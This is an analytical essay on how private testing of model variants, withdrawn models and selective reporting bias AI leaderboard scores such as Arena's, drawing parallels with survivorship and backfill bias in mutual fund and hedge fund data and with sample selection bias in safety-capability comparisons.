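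To find out how much such data might help, they trained three copies of a small Cohere model on data containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena conversations. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using another AI model as the judge. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data brought no general improvement.

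Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions without human votes, so it can't show what would happen on the live site. This is a fair objection to using ArenaHard to estimate the size of the effect. But a developer can also use a private test to improve its next variant, not just to choose among existing ones. Some of the gain would then be real, because voters would still prefer the new variant, but an analyst who used Arena ratings as the capability score would mistake that gain for greater general ability.

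### Llama 4 and the variant that nobody could download

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its Maverick model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena, according to *Arena (AI platform)*, a copy of the site's Wikipedia article. But the version ranked was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", not the one Meta had released for download.

In a statement on April 8, reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena also said that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what it expected from developers. It released more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could judge the answers, and said it would add the downloadable version to the board and update its policies.

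This is a different problem from best-of-N selection. If a developer tests ten variants and releases the winner, the published score may be too high, but it is still a score for the model that people can use. Maverick's score came from an experimental variant that differed from the released model. This is similar to a fund company opening one fund and advertising the record of another.

Under Arena's 2026 policy, a developer whose model gets a public score shortly before its release must confirm in writing that the model on Arena is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test it again.

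The mismatch may have gone beyond Arena. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

Suppose one variant scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in conversation, and another scores 65 and 75. A developer that publishes the better result on each test reports 80 and 75, a combination that neither variant achieved. Reporting a single variant would mean accepting a lower score on one of the tests.

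LeCun's remark does not prove that Meta did this. He had said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, he was leaving in open disagreement with the company's direction, and he did not specify which models or benchmarks he meant. But he held a senior position at Meta at the time, and the experimental Maverick is a documented example of what he described.

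### Private testing becomes a business

In September 2025 Arena began charging for evaluations. LMArena's *AI Evaluations* announced a service for AI developers and other businesses. The service includes detailed analysis of how users judged a model, samples of their feedback and guaranteed delivery dates. Arena promised to use the same method for every model, including those "awaiting release", and to give none preferential treatment. It also promised flexible pricing for nonprofit institutions and developers of open-weight models.

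The service grew quickly. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June 2026 it had reached $100 million in annualized revenue, the amount it would earn in a year at its current rate. Customers pay based on usage. The private-market research firm Sacra thinks the early revenue came mainly from a few leading AI developers and big companies.

Arena therefore tends to earn more when a developer runs more evaluations, for example by comparing ten variants instead of testing a single finished model. As a result, Arena now has a financial reason not to limit the number of variants. It is hard to judge how strong that reason is, because Arena has not published how much of its revenue comes from unreleased models. There is no evidence that paying customers get higher scores.

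In October 2026, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that investors had valued Arena at $3.1 billion. At the same time, Arena released an Alignment Index, which is meant to measure how far AI departs from human values in real use. If developers can test variants on that index before release, they will be able to choose among them by safety score, as they now can by users' votes.

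### Private tests since 2025

Nobody seems to have published a newer count of private variants by developer. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (September 2026) was written without a complete record of private candidates.

The practice has continued. OpenAI tested GPT-5 under the codename "summit", according to Wikipedia, and LMArena confirmed that "Nano-Banana" was the codename of Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. These examples are themselves subject to survivorship bias, because a codename usually becomes known when the developer releases the model and takes credit for it. The codenames of abandoned variants tend to stay unexplained, like the 14 that Singh and colleagues could not trace.

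Other leaderboards also sell private tests. Design Arena, where users vote on designs made by AI models, launched in July 2025. Sacra's *Design Arena* reports that leading AI developers pay the company for private evaluations, data on users' preferences and benchmark results timed for launch day. Sacra estimates Design Arena's annualized revenue at $60 million in July 2026.

Many ordinary benchmarks have public questions and scoring programs, so a developer can test as many variants as it likes on its own computers, without an outside company. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants only because Arena's scores depend on public votes, which meant Meta had to put its variants where other people could see them. If a developer compares fifty variants on a published set of safety questions, outsiders have no such way to count them.

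## How much choosing the best variant raises its score

How much choosing the best variant raises its score depends on how many variants the developer tested, how much they differ in quality, and how noisy the test is. An outsider who knew only the number of variants couldn't work out the gain. If 27 variants were equally good and the test had no error, they would all get the same score and the developer would gain nothing by choosing.

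The calculation starts from a variant's true score, the score it would get after an unlimited number of votes or questions. Suppose the true scores of N variants vary around an average μ with a standard deviation of t, and the test adds an error with a standard deviation of s. Variant k then gets a measured score of

Xₖ = μ + dₖ + εₖ,

where dₖ is the distance of its true score from the average and εₖ is the error. If all the d's and ε's are independent, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(t² + s²).

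If they also follow a normal distribution, the highest of the N measured scores lies on average e(N) standard deviations above μ. The earlier example of ten funds used the same multiplier, with the best fund about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The winner's expected excess over the average variant is therefore

e(N) × √(t² + s²).

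The developer sees only d + ε for each variant. A variant with a high sum probably has both a good true score and a lucky error, and on average each contributes in proportion to its variance. So on average, a share t²/(t² + s²) of the winner's excess is real and the rest is luck. The lucky part, called the winner's curse, is how much the published score overstates the published model's own quality.

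### An illustration with 27 variants

The audit found 27 Meta variants on Arena's main board. With N = 27, and assuming that t is 15 Arena points and s is 10, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √325, or about 18 points, and the winner should score about 36 points above the average variant. The real share of that lead is 225/325, or 69%, so about 25 points are real and 11 are luck.

These values are only an illustration. An s of 10 corresponds to about 1,200 votes per variant, which is realistic for a private test. However, outsiders don't know how much Meta's variants differed. The table shows the result for other numbers of variants, rounded to whole points.

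| Variants tested | e(N) | Expected excess | Real difference | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 28 | 19 | 9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 36 | 25 | 11 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 41 | 28 | 12 |

The first few variants raise the best score the most. Going from two to ten adds about 18 points, while going from 27 to 50 adds fewer than 5.

With four times as many votes, s falls to 5, and the luck in the score of the best of 27 variants drops from 11 points to 3. The real part of the gain rises from 25 points to 28 because the developer is more likely to pick a variant that is truly good.

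Luck also contributes less when the variants differ more. With s back at 10 and t raised to 30, 57 points of the winner's lead over the average are real and only 6 are luck, because the best variant will usually win without a lucky error. Luck contributes most when the variants are identical. The winner of 27 identical variants would score 20 points above the average, all from luck.

### Variants that share their errors

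The assumption of independent errors is reasonable on Arena, where each variant answers different prompts from different visitors. It is much less reasonable on a benchmark with fixed questions, because questions that happen to suit one variant probably suit the others too.

If the errors of any two variants have a correlation of ρ, each error consists of a shared part with variance ρs² and a separate part with variance (1 − ρ)s². The shared part raises or lowers every variant's score by the same amount, so it can't affect which one wins, and it averages zero over many possible sets of questions. The formula for the effect of selection should therefore use (1 − ρ)s² in place of s². A correlation of 0.75 reduces the effective s from 10 to 5, as quadrupling the votes would.

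This means that if variants are equally good, choosing the best of 27 whose scores have a correlation of 0.75 raises the score by luck about as much as choosing the best of four independent ones. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* calculates a slightly different quantity, the lead over a competitor that would be hard to explain by luck. Under its assumptions, 27 correlated variants require the same lead as between 5 and 19 independent ones. The range is wide because the correlation is hard to estimate. In one small family of models it was 0.46 or 0.92, depending on whether one treats single questions or whole subjects as the random sample.

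Variants that start from the same base model may also have similar true scores, which the formula represents separately, by a smaller t.

### Luck at the top of public benchmarks

The same arithmetic applies to a public leaderboard, where the winner is the best of many companies' entries. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the luck in the top score on 14 leaderboards. For each leaderboard, they drew thousands of random sets of tasks from the benchmark, re-ranked all the models on each set, and recorded how much higher the winner scored on that set than on the whole benchmark. They then scaled the average excess to the benchmark's full size. Every model faces the same tasks in each draw, so the method preserves any correlation between the models' errors.

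The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded 1 point on seven of the 14. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made up of 500 tasks in repairing real software, two of the 173 entries tied for the lead at 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 points of that score. The top score on the benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

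The largest estimates, 3.86 and 3.07 points, came from tests with only 50 tasks. Halving the effect of luck takes roughly four times as many tasks, just as halving s on Arena takes four times as many votes. The estimate is also larger when the leading models have similar scores. Two tests of customer-service agents, one for retail and one for telecoms, each had 114 tasks and seven models. The estimate was 2.2 points for retail, where five models were too close to tell apart, and 0.2 for telecoms, where one model was clearly ahead.

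These figures don't account for how each company chose its entry. If a company chose from many private variants, the method can't detect that earlier selection, and Xu and colleagues warn that selective reporting can add further bias. The formula gives a rough estimate of how much. A score of 79% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants whose errors have a correlation of 0.75 would score about 1.8 points too high, twice the estimate for the public leaders.

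### The dispute over the simulation

Singh and colleagues simulated best-of-N selection on Arena by drawing variants' scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200. For each number of variants from one to 50, they drew 100 sets of scores and averaged the highest score from each set. The simulation therefore measures how far the best score exceeds the mean, including any part due to real differences between variants. For a given number of variants, the size of this excess depends entirely on the standard deviation they chose.

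The long version of their audit gives two inconsistent results. The main text puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants, while an appendix puts it at 50 points from 20. Twenty draws can't have a lower expected maximum than ten draws from the same distribution. By the formula above, the first result implies a standard deviation of 65 points and the second implies 27. Arena's reply mentions an "original plot", so the 50-point figure may come from a revision that left the main text unchanged.

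Singh, Nan and colleagues ran a second simulation, which they presented at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2025. One developer tests several variants and another submits a single model. The first developer's variants are worse on average, but the best of them can still rank above the other developer's model.

Arena objected that the spread in the first simulation was "arbitrarily chosen" and had nothing to do with real scores. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes a different simulation, which started from real Arena data and entered many identical variants. With identical variants t is zero, so any excess must be luck. Arena put it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. (This happens to equal the luck in the illustration above, which has fewer variants and noisier scores.)

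The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck are close. The audit's appendix also gives a gain of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. That figure uses √(2 ln N), a common approximation of e(N) that is about 24% too high for 50 variants. The exact multiplier gives 14 points, compared with Arena's 11.

The appendix and *Feedback on Figure 7* disagree about whether the real part of the gain should be called bias. The appendix gives another example, with 50 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and calls the entire gain of about 56 points bias. With the exact multiplier, the gain is 47 points, of which 43 are real and 4 are luck. The appendix warns that this bias would remain even with unlimited votes. The gain would remain, but only because the chosen variant really is better than the others. *Feedback on Figure 7* makes the same criticism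 and adds that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

Arena is right if the question is whether the published score overstates the published model's quality. Someone choosing a chatbot benefits from the part of the excess that reflects a better model, and is misled only by the part due to luck. But people also use the leaderboard to compare companies, and the second simulation is relevant to that use. If one company picks from 27 variants and another submits the only model it made, the ranking doesn't show which company builds better models on average. The whole excess matters for that comparison, and for anyone who treats released models as a fair sample of the models developers build.

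Arena's figure of 11 points also depends on the 3,000 votes. Its current policy allows a private test to end after 1,000 votes. If each variant received 1,000, the best of 50 identical variants would score about 25 points too high.

Arena says that the luck "quickly goes to zero" as new votes arrive. The speed depends on whether the old votes stay in the score. If they do, new votes dilute the luck without removing it, much as the fund with a first-year alpha of 8 points still showed an average of 4 after an ordinary second year. A model that is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes would still be about 7 points too high after 2,000 more, and about 1 point too high after 27,000 more. In its reply, Arena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it planned to mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. In this example, Arena would remove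 the label while more than half of the luck was still in the score.

### Two experiments on the live site

Singh and colleagues also tried best-of-two selection on Arena itself. In March 2025 they entered two copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model that can answer questions about images, without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models scored between them.

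Arena replied that the comparison had left out the confidence intervals. It gave the scores as 1069 ± 27 and 1054 ± roughly 20. If these are 95% intervals, the standard errors are about 14 and 10 points, and the standard error of the difference is √(14² + 10²), or about 17 points. Two identical models measured this imprecisely would differ by 14 points on average, and by 17 or more about a third of the time, so noise alone is enough to explain the result.

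But this doesn't refute the audit, because a developer can exploit noise. If it tested two copies of the same model and published only the higher of two such scores, it would gain about 7 points on average. Arena also wrote that it had no evidence the rankings would differ. That may be true of the official ranks, since models can share a rank unless one is clearly better, but four other models still scored between the two copies.

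The intervals also suggest that each test had far fewer than 3,000 votes, since 3,000 votes would give a standard error of about 6 points. If 50 identical variants had scores as noisy as these two, luck would raise the highest score by about 27 points.

In the other experiment, Singh and colleagues entered two different variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B. Cohere had rated both as strong candidates for release based on internal tests, and each was slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. The variants scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

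Arena's reply gives no intervals for this pair. If they were as wide as for the smaller model, noise alone would produce a gap of 38 points or more only about 3% of the time, so the variants probably did differ in true score, though by how much is uncertain. With the t of 15 from the illustration, about 23 of the 38 points would reflect a difference in true score. Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the extreme ends of what the variants obtained. If they picked these two from a larger set, the gap is partly a result of selection and the 3% is too low.

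The 32B pair is closer to ordinary practice because a developer would rarely enter the same model twice. It is also weaker evidence of a winner's curse, because much of the gap would probably remain after more votes.

### Gains that count only on the test

A real difference on Arena may not reflect a difference in general ability. A developer can raise μ, the average of all its variants, by training them for the prompts that Arena's visitors tend to type. In the ArenaHard experiment described earlier, training on Arena conversations raised a small Cohere model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 23.5% to 49.9% without making it better at general academic questions.

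This gain is far larger than the noise in a test of 500 prompts. On the chess scale, it equals a little over 200 points, compared with 36 for choosing the best of 27 variants in the illustration. Singh and colleagues trained only three copies and did not try to find the best training settings, so a company with more data might gain even more. But their starting model was well behind Llama, and a model already near the top would probably gain less.

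As Arena objected, ArenaHard is not the live site. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, which means the two usually agree across many models. But training on Arena data could raise a model's ratings from the AI judge more than its ratings from human voters, and the correlation across other models wouldn't show this. The 200 points are therefore not an estimate of what Arena data would add on the live site. Singh and colleagues originally reported a relative gain of up to 112% "on the arena distribution", meaning on prompts like Arena's. Their conference abstract now names ArenaHard as the test, which is more accurate.

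Developers can still expect some gain on the live site, because prompts recur. Of the single-turn prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% including near-copies. A developer that collects one month's prompts therefore sees some of the next month's in advance.

Choosing among variants can favor this kind of specialization even if the developer never trains on Arena data. Suppose the variants' true Arena scores differ partly in general ability, with a standard deviation of 9 points, and partly in how well their style suits Arena's voters, with a standard deviation of 12. If the two are independent, t is √(9² + 12²), or 15, as before. The best of 27 again scores 36 points above average, but 9 of those points now come from general ability, 16 from appeal to Arena's voters and 11 from luck. More votes would reduce the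 points from luck but not the 16 from appeal to voters. Someone who used the score to measure general ability would overestimate it by 27 points, of which the winner's curse accounts for only 11.

### Why a model keeps part of its lead

Evans found that funds lost their lead from incubation after they opened to the public. In the formula, t is zero for funds whose managers have no skill, so the winner's lead is all luck and its expected lead in the next period is zero. Any real advantages, such as subsidies, apparently also ended when the funds opened.

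A model's real advantage can last after release because the developer can publish the exact variant it tested. A released model keeps the same abilities as long as its weights are unchanged, whereas a fund manager has to find new investments in a new market each year. In the illustration, the winner would keep an average of 25 of its 36 points on a fresh test.

Those 25 points could still shrink if Arena's visitors changed what they asked for. Singh and colleagues found that Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and a variant chosen for its English answers might score lower after such a shift. But these shifts take months and can also raise the variant's score.

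An analyst would therefore correct too much by treating a model's whole excess as temporary, although that would be right for a fund without skill. In the illustration, subtracting 36 points from the winner's score would give the average variant's score and understate the released model's performance by 25 points.

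## Funds that close and models that are withdrawn

If a fund does badly after opening to the public, its company may close it or merge it into another fund, and a database that covers only live funds then drops its whole history. Excluding the private returns from before launch removes the bias from incubation, but it doesn't correct for this second bias.

Suppose five public funds have alphas of +3, +1, 0, −2 and −7 points in some year. The last fund then closes, and the database drops it. Anyone who later looks up that year will conclude that the average alpha was +0.5, when it was actually −1.

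Swedroe's *How Survivorship Biases Happen* describes a case found by the fund research firm Lipper. The 568 stock funds that existed in 1986 returned 13.4% that year. By 1996, 24% of them had disappeared, and the 1986 return of the remaining funds was 14.7%. If these are simple averages, the funds that disappeared returned only about 9.3% in 1986.

### How much closed funds matter

To measure the bias, researchers can start from a list of funds made before anyone could know which would fail. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1995), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, did this with funds that existed at the end of 1976. If a fund merged, they used the merger terms to calculate what its investors received.

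Elton and colleagues restated their main results in *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database* (2001). Of 188 US stock funds with at least $15 million each, 42 had merged into other funds by the end of 1993. The survivors had an average alpha of −0.13% a year, and the merged funds −2.88%. Elton and colleagues estimated the survivorship bias at 0.91 percentage points a year. Weighting the two alphas by the number of funds gives only 0.61 points, so the 0.91 must come from a different calculation. Properly measured alphas in this literature average about −0.7% a year, so a bias of 0.91 points is enough to make the average fund look skilled.

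*Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) used a much larger sample of 2,071 US stock funds from 1962 to 1995. By the end, 725 of them had disappeared, mostly through mergers (417) and liquidations (258). Only about 3.6% of funds disappeared in a typical year, but those that did had trailed the survivors by about 4 percentage points a year.

A more recent estimate is somewhat lower. *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, by the fund company Dimensional, reports that the median alpha from 1991 to 2020 was −0.84% a year among surviving US funds and −1.44% among all funds, a bias of 0.60 percentage points. Part of the difference from older estimates may come from using the median, which a few disastrous funds hardly affect.

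A database that lists closed funds can still have survivorship bias if their returns are missing. The Center for Research in Security Prices (CRSP) sold a database with "Survivor Bias Free" in its title. Elton and colleagues found that it listed the closed funds but had no monthly returns for 51 of the 154 smallest funds from their 1976 list, and 50 of those 51 had merged or closed. They estimated that studies using the monthly returns would overstate average alpha by 0.36 points a year.

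### Why the bias grows with the length of the sample

For every possible sample period of a given length in their data, Carhart and colleagues compared the returns of funds still operating at the end of the period with those of all funds. The returns in the table are relative to those of funds with the same investment objective.

| Length of sample | Survivors, % a year | All funds, % a year | Bias, points a year |
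|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 5 years | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 10 years | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| 15 years | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| 34 years | 1.30 | 0.24 | 1.06 |

The yearly survivorship bias is larger in longer samples because companies look back over several years of a fund's performance when deciding whether to close it. Carhart and colleagues prove that if companies judged each fund only on its latest year, the yearly bias would be the same at every sample length, even though more funds close in 15 years than in one.

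Suppose companies close a fund when its total return over the last two years is too low, and a researcher collects the survivors at the end of 1995. A fund's 1995 return has counted in only one decision, at the end of that year. Its 1990 return counted in two, first combined with 1989 and then with 1991. A terrible 1990 return could have led the company to close the fund in either year, so the 1990 returns that remain look better than the 1995 ones. A one-year sample contains only returns that have counted once. As the sample covers more years, a larger share of its returns have counted twice, so the bias rises, then levels off when nearly all of them have.

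Carhart and colleagues also simulated an industry in which 3.5% of funds close each year. When companies judged funds on one year of performance, the bias was 0.40 points at every sample length. When they judged on five years, it rose from 0.20 points in a one-year sample to 0.66 in a 30-year one. The real bias rises more steeply, probably because companies' decisions are more complicated than a fixed cutoff.

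### False signs of skill

Closures can also distort comparisons between funds by making luck look like lasting skill, as Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann, Roger Ibbotson and Stephen Ross showed in 1992. Their contribution was this argument rather than an estimate of the average bias. Carhart and colleagues summarise the argument.

Suppose no manager has any skill, and luck makes annual returns vary with a standard deviation of 5 points for cautious funds and 15 for risky ones. Any fund that loses more than 5 points in a year closes. In the first year, the surviving cautious funds will average about +1.4 and the surviving risky ones about +9, because a risky fund that avoids the cutoff has often had a very good year. The same happens the next year, so a researcher who sees only the survivors will find that the funds that did best in the first year tended to do best again in the second.

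Closing funds based on several years of performance has the opposite effect, because funds that did badly twice are the most likely to close. The bad years left in the data then come disproportionately from funds that recovered, so performance seems to reverse. In real fund data, Carhart and colleagues found that leaving out closed funds weakened the evidence that good performance lasts, so this second effect was apparently stronger.

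### Hedge funds that bring their history with them

Hedge funds, which are private investment partnerships, don't have to publish their returns. Many report to commercial databases, mainly to attract investors, and a fund that joins can add its earlier returns. Funds are more likely to join after a good run, which creates what is called backfill bias. This selection is much like incubation, except that the fund's managers decide when to start reporting and no regulator has a record of the funds that never reported.

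Estimates of backfill bias vary partly because researchers report two different quantities. One is the gap between a fund's backfilled returns and its later ones. Jorion and Schwarz (2017), in *The Fix is In*, cite an earlier estimate that this gap is 7.3 percentage points a year. The other is the error in the average over the whole record, which is the gap multiplied by the backfilled share of the record. If two of a fund's six years of returns are backfilled, a gap of 7.3 points makes its average about 2.4 points a year too high.

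In a January 2008 draft, Rajesh Aggarwal and Philippe Jorion selected 923 hedge funds that had almost no backfill because they began reporting within 180 days of starting. According to LeCompte's *The Outperformance of (Truly) New Hedge Funds*, they estimated that backfill overstates returns by about 5 percentage points a year over a fund's first three years. Even without backfill, new funds beat comparable ones by 2.71 points a year in their first two years and by 0.38 points later, so the early success of hedge funds is partly real. The published version, *The performance of emerging hedge funds and managers* (Aggarwal and Jorion, 2010), also finds early outperformance, with performance falling by 0.42 points for each year of age.

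Some of what looks like backfill is survivorship bias. TASS, a large hedge fund database, merged with another called Tremont. Aggarwal and Jorion (2010), in *Hidden Survivorship in Hedge Fund Returns*, concluded that 60% of the funds added to TASS between April 1999 and November 2001 had probably come from a list of funds still alive on March 31, 1999. Their old returns look like backfill, but the bias arose because the list left out funds that had already failed. This bias also averaged more than 5 points a year. Since the two estimates of about 5 points may partly measure the same thing, they shouldn't be added together.

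The usual correction for backfill bias is to cut the first 12 or 24 months from every fund's record. Jorion and Schwarz found that cutting 12 months reduced the proportion of backfilled returns in the data by only 18%, and cutting 24 months reduced it by 28%. Backfill periods vary too much for a fixed cut to work well. They exceed two years for 40% of funds and reach ten years for some.

### Why a complete database can make funds look too bad

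If researchers added every closed fund and all its returns back into the data, their estimate of average alpha would go from too high to too low. Linnainmaa (2010) points out in *Reverse Survivorship Bias* that funds often close after bad luck. A fund that closes at that point never has the ordinary years that would have pulled its average back up.

Take four funds with a true alpha of zero, and let luck add or subtract 5 points each year. Two funds lose 5 points in the first year and close. The other two gain 5 points and stay open for a second year, in which one gains another 5 and the other loses 5. Their two-year averages are +5 and 0. The average alpha now depends on how an analyst counts:

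| What the analyst averages | Average alpha |
|---|---|
| The two surviving funds | +2.5 |
| All four funds, each counted once | −1.25 |
| All six years of returns, each counted once | 0 |

The second row has no missing data, yet it makes the managers look worse than they are. In Linnainmaa's notation, a fund that lasts T periods with luck of ε in each has an expected average of

α + cov(1/T, Σε),

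where cov is the covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to be high while the other is low. Bad luck shortens a fund's life and so raises 1/T, which makes the covariance negative. In the example it is −1.25. The last row of the table comes out right because good and bad luck cancel in the total, which is also why the bias doesn't affect estimates of what investors as a group could earn.

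To measure the effect, Linnainmaa built a model in which investors gradually learn how good each fund is, and fitted it to 2,599 US funds that started in 1984 or later. The average measured alpha was −0.71% a year, but the model's estimate of the true average was +0.05%, a bias of 0.76 percentage points. The bias was 0.83 and 0.85 points with two other ways of adjusting for risk. If these estimates are right, reverse survivorship bias is nearly as large as ordinary survivorship bias.

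In the fitted model, a typical fund closed when investors' estimate of its alpha had slipped from +0.05% to just −0.21%. But the measured alphas of closed funds were far lower, mostly because of bad luck, and averaged −4.1% for funds that closed in their first two years.

The direction of the bias is much more certain than its size. In the 2010 draft of *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, practically no fund had an estimated true alpha above 2% after adjustment for four factors, but in the published version (Linnainmaa, 2013), about 12% did. The estimated distribution of skill therefore depends a lot on the details of the model. The direction of the bias follows from the formula whenever bad luck makes a fund more likely to close.

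### Models that Arena stopped testing

Arena retires a public model by no longer entering it in battles. Singh and colleagues found that by April 2025 Arena had almost stopped entering 205 of 243 public models (84%) in battles. The site's public code listed only 47 models as retired.

The audit describes all 205 as silently retired, but that can't be quite right. The two counts add up to 252, nine more than the total number of models, so at least nine of the 205 were on the official list. If all 47 listed models were among the 205, Arena retired 158 without listing them, still more than three times as many as it listed.

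The audit also reports that 64% of the 205 silently retired models were open, meaning that anyone could download their weights. That would be 131 models, but the audit counts only 124 open models in total, 83 of them open-weight and 41 fully open-source. It also gives retirement rates of 87.8% for open-weight models, 89% for open-source and 80% for proprietary. Applied to 83, 41 and the remaining 119 models, those rates give almost exactly 205 retirements, of which about 110, or just over half, are open. The counts may refer to slightly different sets of models, but the rates seem more reliable than the 64% figure. Arena retired open models somewhat more often than proprietary ones, though it retired most of both.

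In its reply to the audit, Arena listed several claims it considered false but did not include the 205 retirements. It promised to be clearer about how it retires models and to mark the ones it had retired. Arena stated in its April 2026 policy that a public list records every model retired from battles. It gave three examples of reasons for retiring a model: the public can no longer use it, its series has a newer version, or several developers offer cheaper models that score higher.

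Retiring a model from Arena is less drastic than deleting a fund from a database, because the model's old score remains, though it stops changing. This could cause a small reverse survivorship bias. Under an earlier rule that Singh and colleagues quote, Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if more than three developers offered higher-scoring models for the same price or less. A model whose score was low by chance would be more likely to meet that condition, and would then get no new votes to correct the score. But the standard error after 3,000 votes is only about 6 points, so the bias can't be large. Luck matters far more for funds. In Linnainmaa's model, luck alone gives a fund's yearly return a standard deviation of 8.5 percentage points, while true alphas differ by much less.

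Retiring a model can also affect the scores of the models that stay, because Arena keeps old battles in the calculation. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among four models while users' prompts shifted from one kind of task to another. Model B had a 90% chance of beating model D on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When D was retired halfway through, B's early wins still counted, but the two were never compared on the tasks where D was better, so B ranked too high and D too low.

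A second simulation, with seven models, limited which pairs could be matched. If two models have never been matched, the scoring method can compare them only through a chain of shared opponents. With too few of these connections, it ranked four of the seven models wrongly. Singh and colleagues used hypothetical win rates in both simulations, so the results show that retiring models can distort a leaderboard, but they don't show that it has distorted Arena's.

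### Models that nobody can query

A model that is no longer on Arena may still be available elsewhere. If its weights are public, a researcher with enough computing power can run it years later.

Once a developer shuts off a closed model, outsiders can't collect its answers to a new safety benchmark. They still have its published scores and perhaps some saved answers, which they can grade in a new way. In contrast, Carhart and his colleagues could apply his four-factor method of adjusting returns, published in 1997, to funds that had closed decades earlier, because the method needs nothing from a fund except its past returns.

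Suppose a developer releases a closed model in March 2025 and shuts it off in February 2026, and a university publishes a test of resistance to jailbreaks in May 2026. The model's capability score C is still on record from older benchmarks, but it will never have a safety score S on the new test. It is therefore missing from the reference population for that test, even though its developer hid nothing about it.

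Under Arena's 2026 policy, a developer must keep a newly launched model accessible for at least 30 days, or Arena will remove it from the leaderboard. That is long enough to collect votes, but the developer could still withdraw the model before the next safety benchmark comes out.

The direction of the bias is harder to determine for models than for funds, which disappear mainly because they did badly. A developer may withdraw a model simply because it has a newer one, and the older model could have been either more or less safe. If developers mostly withdraw older closed models, nearly all the older models still available for a new benchmark will be open. If closed and open models of that age differed in safety, the fitted line will be wrong at the end where the older and weaker models lie.

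## How unreleased models distort the relation between safety and capability

Unreleased variants are easier to reason about than withdrawn models because the developer usually compared them with the variants it released. How much their absence distorts a safety residual depends on which properties the developer compared.

An analyst who fits a line through published safety and capability scores can get the wrong line for all the models that developers build, including the ones they don't release. This can happen even if every published score is exact, no variant was chosen because of a lucky score, and every score belongs to the model that the public can use.

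*Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) explains how a selected sample can distort the measured relation between two variables. In one example, researchers see a woman's wage only if she has a job, and she is more likely to take a job if the pay is good. A woman with little schooling may therefore appear in the data only if her wage offer was unusually good for her schooling, which makes schooling look less valuable than it is.

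For models, the same reasoning gives

average safety of released models at capability C = a + bC + (their average u).

Here u is the part of a model's safety that capability doesn't predict. It averages zero at every level of capability across all variants, but may not among released models. Heckman treated the average among released models as a variable omitted from the regression. If that average changes with capability, the fitted slope is wrong.

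### Three ways of choosing the top half

In a hypothetical, very large pool of variants from the whole industry, capability and safety are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.60. The best-fit line through all the variants so has a slope of 0.60 and passes through the origin. Developers score the variants in some way and release the top half.

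Keeping only the top half of a normal distribution removes a share k = 2/π of its variance, or about 0.637. Let p be the correlation between capability and the score that decides release, and q the correlation between safety and that score. Among the released models,

Var(C) = 1 − kp²

Var(S) = 1 − kq²

Cov(C, S) = 0.60 − kpq.

The slope is Cov(C, S) / Var(C), and the correlation is Cov(C, S) / √(Var(C) × Var(S)).

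| What decides release | p | q | Var(C) | Var(S) | Cov(C, S) | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all variants) | – | – | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Capability alone | 1 | 0.60 | 0.363 | 0.771 | 0.218 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Safety alone | 0.60 | 1 | 0.771 | 0.363 | 0.218 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Capability plus safety | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.491 | 0.491 | 0.091 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

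If developers choose which variants to release by capability alone, the slope stays the same. Their choice doesn't depend on u, so u still averages zero at every level of capability, and the stronger half of the variants lies along the same line as the whole pool. But the correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.41, because released models vary less in capability than the whole pool does, while the variation in safety unrelated to capability is unchanged. Statisticians call this range restriction. Universities encounter it when they check their entrance exams, because exam scores predict grades less well among admitted students than they would among all applicants.

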